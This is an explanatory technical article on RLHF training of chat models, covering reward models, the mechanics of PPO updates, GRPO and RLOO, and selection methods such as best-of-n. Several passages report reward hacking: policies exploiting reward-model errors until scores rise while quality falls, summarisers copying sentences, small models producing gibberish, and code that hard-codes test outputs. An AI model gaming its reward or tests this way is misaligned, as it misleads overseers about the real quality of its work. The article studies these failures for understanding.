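# PPO fine-tuning of chat models against learned rewards, compared with selecting or reweighting generated samples

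## Learned rewards and two ways to train on them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can specify, such as clarity, tact or the right amount of detail. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second neural network learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and the developer trains the language model to write higher-scoring answers.

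More than one algorithm can carry out that last step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which the early RLHF systems used, samples answers and raises or lowers the probability of every token (a word or a piece of one) in them according to how the answers scored. A simpler family of methods selects the high-scoring answers, or gives them more weight, and trains the model to imitate them. Both approaches use the same scores and can raise them, but they may differ in how smoothly training runs, how good the answers are, and how far training exploits mistakes in the scores.

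### The policy and its starting point

A language model writes one token at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; the software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a situation. Here the prompt is the situation, the answer is the action and the language model is the policy. Nathan Lambert points out in the RLHF Book (2026) that this is simpler than classical reinforcement learning, because an answer does not normally determine the next prompt and a single score covers the whole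 answer. The score does not show which of several hundred tokens made the answer good or bad.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. The developer collects prompts with good answers, known as demonstrations, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

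$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer and skips those of the prompt. Each demonstration pushes the probability of its own tokens up, and the loss has no term for an answer that the model should avoid. The fine-tuned model then has two uses in RLHF: it is the policy's starting point, and a frozen copy of it, the reference model, gives the developer something to measure the policy's drift against.

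*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives three practical reasons to go further than demonstrations. Good demonstrations are expensive, many desirable properties have no single correct answer to demonstrate, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts tokens with a small layer that has a single output. To train it on comparisons they need a formula that links scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If two answers to the same prompt have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 is

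$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 differ by 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the collected comparisons. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 otherwise. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice, which is 0.27 if the judge chose the higher-scoring answer and 0.73 otherwise. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on its weights.

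The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 also give a preference probability of 73%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted preference. A score of 2 for advice on a recipe and 1 for advice on a tax return is therefore no evidence that the recipe advice is better, since no judge compared the two. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly notes that learned utilities are comparable only where similar training comparisons connect them. Rescaling does not remove the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) shifted and scaled its reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over the original model's answers, but this sets one zero for the whole dataset and leaves the level on each prompt arbitrary.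 These arbitrary levels can affect a training rule such as "keep every answer that scores above 1", but not one that ranks answers within a prompt.

The score is also a proxy for judges' choices, which are themselves a proxy for what makes an answer good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards a wrong answer for its confidence. Judges also disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of sentiment comparisons and 46% of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such noise, but it assumes that one number captures an answer's merit and that all annotators share the same scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these among the assumptions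 that often fail in practice. If half the annotators prefer brief answers and half prefer thorough ones, a single score doesn't describe either group's preferences.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on such a proxy, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text while skipping irrelevant openings. Labellers significantly preferred the results to summaries written by people, though not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned the labellers' preferences well enough, and the problem was how the labellers judged the summaries.

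### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The policy samples four answers, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The table shows how strongly each answer counts in three simple versions of training.

| Answer | Score | PPO: score minus a predicted 0.5 | Keep only the best | Weight all, in proportion to $e^{\text{score}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
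| A | 2 | +1.5 | 1 | 0.64 |
| B | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| D | −1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.03 |

PPO compares each answer's score with the reward predicted by an additional network, the critic. The score minus the prediction is the advantage. (The critic makes a prediction at every token, but the table simplifies this to one number per answer.) Training raises the probability of the tokens in A and B and lowers that of the tokens in C and D, within limits that stop any one round from changing the policy too much. The developer then discards the four answers, samples new ones from the updated policy, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

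Selection keeps only answer A and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on it, as if a person had written it as a demonstration. Answers B, C and D have no direct influence. Because probabilities must sum to one, other answers lose whatever A gains, but the loss may fall on a good answer that the policy did not sample rather than on D. Reward-weighted training uses all four answers, with weights that are never negative. Even D therefore gets a slight push upwards, though the larger pushes on A and B may outweigh it.

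PPO can directly lower the probability of a bad answer, while selection can do so only by raising the probability of other answers. PPO therefore gets more information from each sample, but reward model errors can also affect it in an additional way. If a good answer gets an undeservedly low score, PPO makes that answer less likely, whereas selection would ignore it.

### Fresh and stale samples

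Training is on-policy if the samples come from the current policy or a version only a few updates old, and off-policy if they come from a different model or a much older version. The mathematics behind PPO assumes samples from the current policy. Meeting this assumption exactly is slow because the machines that update the model would have to wait for those that generate text. The RLHF Book describes current systems that run generation and updates at the same time, on the assumption that nearly on-policy data is good enough.

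Supervised fine-tuning can use text from any source, so training on selected samples can be either off-policy or largely on-policy. It is largely on-policy if the developer selects the best answers, trains on them, then samples from the new policy and repeats the process. An experiment that compares PPO on fresh samples with selection from one old batch therefore changes both the training method and the freshness of the samples. If PPO did better, it would be unclear which difference mattered.

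The reward model can also become less reliable as the policy changes, because it learned from comparisons between the original model's answers and now has to score text unlike them. To counter this, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while PPO ran and retrained the reward model 19 times. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained against a fixed reward model 71% of the time. For continuing a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, the extra comparisons made no clear difference (50% and 52%), possibly because those tasks need little data.

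### Measuring drift from the reference model

The usual measure of how far the policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is then $0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4$, or 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows quickly when the policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely gave. If the reference probabilities had been 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence for a policy at 0.5 and 0.5 would be 1.61 nats.

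RLHF commonly subtracts this quantity, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward. If the two answers score 1.5 and 0.5, changing their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the expected score from 1.0 to 1.3. This gain of 0.3 exceeds the penalty of 0.02 when β is 0.1, but not the penalty of 0.39 when β is 2.

Nobody can sum over every possible answer to a real prompt. Ziegler and colleagues therefore applied the penalty to each sampled answer separately and trained on

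$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which, averaged over the policy's own samples, subtracts exactly β times the divergence. They gave several reasons for doing so. The term encourages varied output, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks it also kept the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers were judging style alone.

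### Learned rewards and verifiers

For some prompts, a program called a verifier can replace the reward model by checking the answer against a known solution or a test. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives unit tests and theorem provers as examples. The RLHF Book compares two prompts. Judging whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear and complete takes a learned reward, but a short script can check the sum of the primes below 20 by finding the final number in the output and comparing it with 77. In a coding example, the script runs a Fibonacci function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and gives a reward of 1 if all three results are right.

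Verifiers also have gaps. A function that hard-codes those three results would pass, but a developer can see that gap by reading the test. A learned reward may be wrong wherever its training comparisons were sparse. Training against it tends to move the policy towards outputs that it scores too highly, until the score still rises while real quality falls (over-optimisation).

Much of the recent work on training algorithms uses verifiers. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) names PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as popular choices for mathematics and code. GRPO is a relative of PPO that replaces the critic with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt. Experiments with verifiers are relevant to chat models because the update rule treats a numerical reward the same way whatever its source. If lowering the probability of failed answers helps on mathematics problems,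 or if samples 50 updates old do harm there, that is some reason to expect the same with a learned reward, though it is weaker evidence than a direct test. A verifier's reward is often just 0 or 1, and a 1 means the same on every prompt, which is not guaranteed for any learned score. When all the answers in a GRPO group are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them; continuous scores rarely tie like this. Many verifier-based runs also drop the KL penalty. These experiments cannot provide direct evidence about exploitation of a reward model, because they don't use one.

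### From 2017 to the move away from PPO

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play, and Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO. Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to language models with a learned reward and a KL penalty in 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward model and PPO the standard recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT followed it closely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons with no separate reward model, appeared in May 2023, and several widely used open models relied on it by the end of that year. GRPO appeared in 2024, other critic-free methods gained ground around the same time, and DeepSeek's R1 brought GRPO and verifiers into general use in 2025. Accounts of PPO's decline differ slightly. *Relax* (2026) describes PPO's objective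 as stable and attributes the decline to the memory and computation its additional networks require. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mentions these requirements, but lists instability first among PPO's faults and adds sensitivity to the scale of the reward.

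## How a PPO update works

In each iteration of PPO, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then uses each answer's score to compute a separate advantage for every token, and training adjusts each token's probability according to its advantage. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. They used batches of 512 answers and stopped after a million answers, or roughly 1,950 iterations.

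Suppose the policy answers the question about the wine stain with three tokens: "Cold", "water" and an end-of-text token. The reward model scores this answer 1.2.

### The four networks

PPO for chat models uses four networks, often of similar size. Training updates the policy and the critic, while the reference model and the reward model stay frozen. At each token, the critic uses the prompt and the answer so far to predict the remaining reward.

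Holding all four networks at once takes a lot of memory. In *Lecture 4* of the course that accompanies his RLHF Book, Lambert gives about 14 GB per network, or 56 GB for all four, if each has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. The policy and the critic need much more memory because they are being trained. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter, which add 56 GB per network in 32-bit precision, and 16-bit gradients add another 14 GB. On those assumptions, the policy and the critic take 84 GB each, the two frozen networks take 14 GB each, and the critic accounts for 43% of the 196 GB total.

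Developers can lower that figure by moving the frozen networks or the optimiser's averages to ordinary CPU memory. Some software instead lets the policy and the critic share most of their layers. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *OpenRLHF* that this can make the resulting model worse. Sharing layers also means the critic can't start as a copy of the reward model, as it usually does.

A copy of the reward model is a natural starting point for the critic because it already turns text into a score, and Huang and colleagues expected it to improve the first updates to the policy. But a reward model learns only from its output at the end-of-text token, and in their models the outputs at all other positions were almost always negative and had no valid meaning. The critic therefore still has to learn to evaluate unfinished answers during PPO. The OpenRLHF software can freeze the policy at first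 so that the critic trains before the policy changes.

### Sampling and scoring

The policy needs a separate pass for each token it generates, whereas the other three networks can process a finished answer in a single pass. When Hu and colleagues profiled PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, sampling took 80% of the training time. They then gave sampling its own GPUs and software built for fast generation, but it still took 263 of the 471 seconds (56%) needed for 1,024 prompts. The sampling GPUs in this setup hold an extra copy of the policy, which the system has to update as the policy changes.

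For each token, the software saves the probability the policy gave it when sampling it, the reference model's probability for it, and the critic's prediction. It also saves one score per answer. Lambert explains that these numbers stay fixed while the policy trains on the batch, and that the software recomputes only the policy's probabilities and the critic's predictions. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. PPO depends on comparing the policy's saved and current probabilities, and with dropout on, two calculations of the same probability would differ even if no parameter had changed.

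Since the score comes from the end-of-text token, an answer that hits the length limit without one has no valid score. The RLHF Book describes runs where this happens regularly and the reward model gives unpredictable scores to the truncated text. The remedy is to give these answers a fixed low score, which Huang and colleagues set at −1. This only works as a penalty if complete answers usually score higher. Their largest reward model gave one complete summary −3.4, which is lower than the penalty score.

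### A reward for every token

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the KL penalty on a whole answer splits into one part per token. Let

$$k_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answer. The reward for token $t$ in an answer of $T$ tokens is then

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta k_t & \text{if } t < T \\ r(x,y) - \beta k_T & \text{if } t = T. \end{cases}$$

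In the example, the log-ratios $k_t$ are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, so the policy gave "Cold" 1.65 times the probability that the reference model gave it, "water" 0.82 times and the end-of-text token 1.35 times. With β at 0.1, the token rewards are −0.05, 0.02 and 1.2 − 0.03 = 1.17. "Water" gets a small bonus because the policy gave it a lower probability than the reference model did. The three rewards add up to 1.14, which is the score of 1.2 minus the penalty of 0.06 for the whole answer.

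The score goes on the last token because the answer is complete only at that point, not because that token deserves the credit. Software pads short answers to a common length, and a program can mistakenly put the score at the end of the padding instead of on the last token that the policy wrote. Lambert lists this mistake among the bugs that produce no error message.

### From rewards to advantages

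Most of the reward arrives at the end of an answer, so PPO has to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to it. The ideal measure is the advantage, which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) defines as the expected total reward if the policy writes a given token and then continues as usual, minus the expected total if it samples that token as usual too. Measuring the advantage directly would take many continuations from every position in every answer, so PPO estimates it from one answer and the critic's predictions.

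Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction, just before token $t$, of all the reward from that token onwards. In the example the critic predicts 0.6 before "Cold", 0.7 after it and 0.9 after "Cold water". Once the answer has ended, the remaining reward is zero. A first estimate of each token's advantage is the amount by which the outlook improved when the policy wrote it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

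A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Chat training almost always sets γ to 1. The RLHF Book explains that the score applies to the whole answer, so there is no principled reason to give its early tokens less credit. In the example, the calculation gives −0.05 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.05 for "Cold", 0.02 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.22 for "water" and 1.17 − 0.9 = 0.27 for the end.

These estimates depend heavily on the critic. If it wrongly predicts 0.7 after "Cold", the estimate for "Cold" is wrong too, and more samples won't correct it. The alternative is to subtract only the prediction at the start from the reward that actually followed. That gives 1.14 − 0.6 = 0.54 for "Cold", 0.49 for "water" and 0.27 for the end. These figures lead to the right update on average even if the critic is poor, but they are noisy, since the result for "Cold" depends on every token that came after it.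 Schulman and colleagues regard bias from the critic as more serious than noise, because it can lead training to a poor policy however much data there is.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) averages over the possibilities between these two. One can follow the actual rewards for $k$ tokens and rely on the critic from there on:

$$A_t^{(k)} = \Big(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j}\Big) + \gamma^k V_{t+k} - V_t.$$

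GAE gives these estimates weights that shrink by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for each extra token:

$$A_t = (1-\lambda)\left(A_t^{(1)} + \lambda A_t^{(2)} + \lambda^2 A_t^{(3)} + \dots\right) = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

For "Cold" the estimates over one, two and three tokens are 0.05, 0.27 and 0.54. With λ at 0.95, their weights are 5%, 4.75% and 90.25%. The third estimate gets all the remaining weight because the answer ends after three tokens, so every longer estimate equals it. The weighted average is 0.50. Setting λ to 0 would use only the one-token estimate, and setting it to 1 would use only the actual outcome.

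Software gets the same result more quickly by working backwards from the last token with $A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$. The last token's advantage is 0.27. For "water" it is 0.22 + 0.95 × 0.27 = 0.48, and for "Cold" it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.50.

| | "Cold" | "water" | End of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to the reference model | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Token reward | −0.05 | 0.02 | 1.17 |
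| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| One-token estimate δ | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Advantage (GAE) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

λ matters more in longer answers. The last δ contains the gap between the actual score and the critic's final prediction. At λ = 0.95, this δ has a weight of only 7% in the advantage of the first token of a 53-token summary, and almost no weight in a chat answer of several hundred tokens. The advantages of early tokens in the chat answer depend on how the critic's predictions changed over the next few dozen tokens, so a bad critic does more damage in long answers than in short ones.

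Many implementations then normalise, or "whiten", the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. This keeps the size of the updates steady from one batch to the next, but subtracting the mean can change an advantage's sign. If the mean advantage in the batch were 0.4, the end-of-text token's advantage of 0.27 would become negative, and PPO would make the token less likely even though the answer went better than the critic had predicted. The rest of the example leaves this step out.

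### From advantages to a gradient

The aim is to raise the expected reward $J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) R(x,y)$, where $R$ is the score minus the KL penalty. The sum has far too many terms to compute, and the reward model scores finished text, so there is no smooth path from the score back through the policy's discrete choices. A standard identity gets round both difficulties. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

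$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so a batch of samples is enough to estimate it. The samples should come from the current policy because the average uses that policy's probabilities.

Subtracting a number $b$ from every reward doesn't change the average, provided that $b$ doesn't depend on the answer. The extra term is $b \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x)$, and it equals zero because the probabilities always add up to one. It does reduce the noise. If all scores lie between 10 and 11, training on the raw scores pushes every sampled answer up by nearly the same amount, and the small differences that matter emerge only after many samples. With 10.5 subtracted, the weaker answers go down straight away. The critic's prediction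 serves this purpose in PPO, with a separate value at each token, and the estimated gradient becomes the average over tokens of

$$A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If every $A_t$ were 1, this would be the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own answers. A PPO update thus starts out as supervised fine-tuning with each token weighted by $A_t$, which can be negative.

### The ratio and the clip

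Sampling is slow, so developers want to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the answers. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that repeated steps with the formula above often change the policy so much that they ruin it. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, put a hard limit on the change per update but needed a more complicated optimiser. PPO gets a similar effect by changing the objective.

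The first part of that change is the probability ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

which divides the token's current probability by its probability at the time of sampling. It equals 1 before the first step. Training on $\rho_t A_t$ corrects for the age of the samples: a token that has become 10% more likely would turn up 10% more often in fresh samples, so it counts for 10% more. The correction is approximate, because it ignores changes in how likely the policy is to write the text before the token.

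On its own, $\rho_t A_t$ has no upper limit when the advantage is positive, and training would keep on raising the ratio. PPO therefore maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \bar\rho_t A_t\big),$$

where $\bar\rho_t$ is the clipped ratio. Clipping replaces a value outside a set range, here $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, with the nearest end of that range. With ε at 0.2 the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The four cases below use an advantage of 0.5, about that of "Cold", and its negative.

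| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | raises the probability |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 | none |
| −0.5 | 1.3 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 | lowers the probability |

At a ratio of 1.3, the probability of "Cold" has already risen by more than 20%. The minimum is the clipped value of 0.60, which stays the same if the ratio changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. At a ratio of 0.7, the minimum is the unclipped value of 0.35, which does change with the ratio, so the gradient pushes the probability back up. A good token can lose probability because all tokens share the same parameters, and updates that help other answers may lower it. Without the minimum, the clipped value of 0.40 would apply at 0.7, and the zero gradient would leave the drop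 uncorrected.

Clipping only removes the gradient of a token whose ratio has already moved far enough. It doesn't bring the ratio back into the range, and one large step or the updates for other tokens can push it well past 1.2. The limit also applies to each token separately, so if all three tokens in the example reached 1.2, the whole answer would be 1.73 times as likely as before.

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective in 2017 on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy, because of a very low score on one task. These results are weak evidence about how much clipping matters for chat models, because the robotics policies were tiny networks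 that started from random parameters, while a chat model starts from a capable policy and usually takes very small steps. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned quickly and had the highest average reward over all of training on 30 of them. It had the best final performance on only 19, against 28 for ACER, a more complicated method.

### Training the critic

The critic learns from the same batch. Its target at each token is its saved prediction plus the advantage, $G_t = V_t^{\text{old}} + A_t$, which in the example gives 1.10, 1.18 and 1.17. These targets are closer to the actual outcome than the predictions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, because they include the reward that arrived. Training reduces the squared error

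$$L_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(V_t - G_t)^2.$$

At the first step, the critic's error at each token equals the advantage before normalisation, so the answers whose values the critic predicts worst change both the policy and the critic most. The token rewards include the KL penalty, so the critic learns to predict the score after that penalty. Its targets therefore shift as the policy moves away from the reference model, even though the reward model is frozen.

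Many implementations also clip the critic. They calculate the loss a second time with the new prediction held within 0.2 of the saved one, and use the larger of the two losses. Suppose the prediction for "Cold" has risen from 0.6 to 0.9. The ordinary loss is 0.02, and the loss at the clipped prediction of 0.8 is 0.05, so the clipped loss is used. Because that loss doesn't depend on the current prediction, the critic learns nothing more from this token until the next batch.

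The software multiplies the critic's loss by a coefficient, subtracts the clipped objective, and minimises the result. Schulman and colleagues also allowed for an entropy bonus to keep the policy's choices varied. In RLHF, the KL penalty partly serves this purpose.

### Several passes over a batch

Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, with one gradient step per pass, as did Huang and colleagues. In the first pass every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. From the second pass on, the ratios move away from 1, and clipping removes the gradient for some tokens.

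Developers can also split the batch into smaller parts and take a step on each one. The default experiment in OpenRLHF makes a single pass over 1,024 answers in parts of 128. The policy has changed by the second part, so clipping can occur even in a single pass. With one pass and no splitting, the ratios stay at 1, and Lambert points out that PPO is then an ordinary policy-gradient method with GAE. This matters when a comparison between "PPO" and a simpler algorithm uses such settings. Samples take a lot of compute to generate, and more passes get more learning out of each one, but the advantages become outdated as the policy changes. Lambert considers the samples too old after about six passes.

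When the passes are over, the current policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the next iteration begins.

### Two restraints on the policy

Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty always compares it with the reference model, so only the KL penalty reflects slow drift over many batches. For example, if the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy's probability for it rises from there by 20% in each of ten iterations, it reaches 0.62 without any ratio above 1.2. The log-ratio to the reference model is then 1.82, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.18 from the reward each time the policy generates the token.

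The KL penalty in RLHF can be confused with one that the 2017 PPO paper tested as a substitute for clipping. The penalty in that paper measured the distance from the previous policy. The algorithm doubled the penalty's coefficient, β, after an update that moved the policy more than 1.5 times the intended distance, and halved it after one that moved the policy less than two thirds of that distance. In the robotics tests, the best version of this penalty scored 0.74, against 0.82 for clipping. The RLHF penalty is meant to keep answers close to text that the reward model can judge.

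A fixed β doesn't determine how far the policy will end up from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes reached quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e).$$

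Suppose the target is 8 nats, as in one of their tests, and the policy has reached 12. The relative error is 0.5, which is clipped to $e = 0.2$, so β rises by 2% per batch and would take 35 batches to double. This slow response keeps one noisy measurement from disturbing the reward, and their summariser's training run, at about 3,900 batches, was long enough for β to adjust. The controller varies β to fix how far the policy drifts, whereas a constant β lets the drift vary.

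Neither version of the penalty distinguishes useful drift from harmful drift. Two of the smallest models that Huang and colleagues trained moved about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. With β at 0.05, the penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from their rewards, but errors in the reward model had raised their scores by more than that, so both runs were successes by the PPO objective. Their summaries strung words together without spaces. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, they beat human-written summaries less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best large model.

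### Doing without the critic

REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method, treats the whole answer as one action. It subtracts a baseline $b$ from the total reward and uses the result for every token:

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The basic policy gradient method takes one gradient step per batch, so it doesn't need PPO's ratio or clip. The simplest baseline to subtract from each reward is the batch average. With a learned reward, this baseline adds noise because the level of the scores on each prompt is arbitrary. If answers about tax score around 1 and answers about recipes around 2, the baseline is about 1.5, and most tax answers count as bad whatever their quality. A baseline doesn't change the average gradient, so these errors cancel out over many samples, but they make individual updates noisier. PPO's critic can reduce this noise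 by learning the usual score for each kind of prompt.

A comparison among answers to the same prompt removes the arbitrary level altogether. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. For the four wine-stain answers with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the advantages are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. GRPO, which the RLHF Book credits to the DeepSeekMath paper, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

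$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

The four answers then get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clip, but it usually moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the loss, so a late token's penalty no longer affects the advantages of earlier tokens.

Subtracting the mean removes the level of the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation also removes their scale. If the four answers had scored 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1, their GRPO advantages would be the same as before. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the original gap of 3 between the best and worst answers means the best is preferred 95% of the time, while a gap of 0.3 means it is preferred only 57% of the time, yet GRPO would give both gaps the same weight in training. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its advantages match those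 of RLOO up to a constant factor.

Dropping the critic reduces the total memory for 7-billion-parameter networks from 196 GB to 112 GB, under the earlier assumptions. It also frees the GPUs assigned to the critic, which were 4 of the 16 in Hu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter set-up. GAE, the critic's loss and the critic's initialisation are no longer needed. Training a chat model against a learned reward still requires the policy, the reward model and, if there is a KL penalty, the reference model.

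Without a critic, GRPO needs more samples per prompt than PPO. PPO can learn from one answer to each prompt because its critic has already learned from earlier batches. GRPO has to estimate the usual reward for a prompt from the current group alone, and with eight independent answers the standard error of that average is about 35% of the standard deviation of the scores. A batch of 512 answers covers 512 prompts in PPO and 64 in GRPO with groups of eight. The policy trains on all the extra answers, but generating them is the slowest step of the process.

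GRPO also uses the same advantage for every token in an answer. In the example, PPO computed advantages of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.27 for "Cold", "water" and the end-of-text token, whereas GRPO would give all three the same number. If one false sentence spoils an otherwise good answer of 500 tokens, GRPO lowers the probability of all 500. An accurate critic's value estimate would drop at the false sentence, and PPO could apply most of the correction there.

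## How selecting and reweighting samples works

A policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by a number that can be negative. Selection and reweighting use the same kind of update but only allow numbers of zero or more. For $n$ sampled answers to a prompt, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x), \qquad w_i \ge 0,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes several reinforcement learning methods with one template of this kind: sample some answers, give each a weight, and make a supervised update. The methods below differ in how they turn scores into weights and in how often they draw new samples.

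### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without training the policy:

1. Sample $n$ answers to the user's prompt.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

The policy's parameters stay the same, so the computation must be repeated for every question. Lambert notes in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

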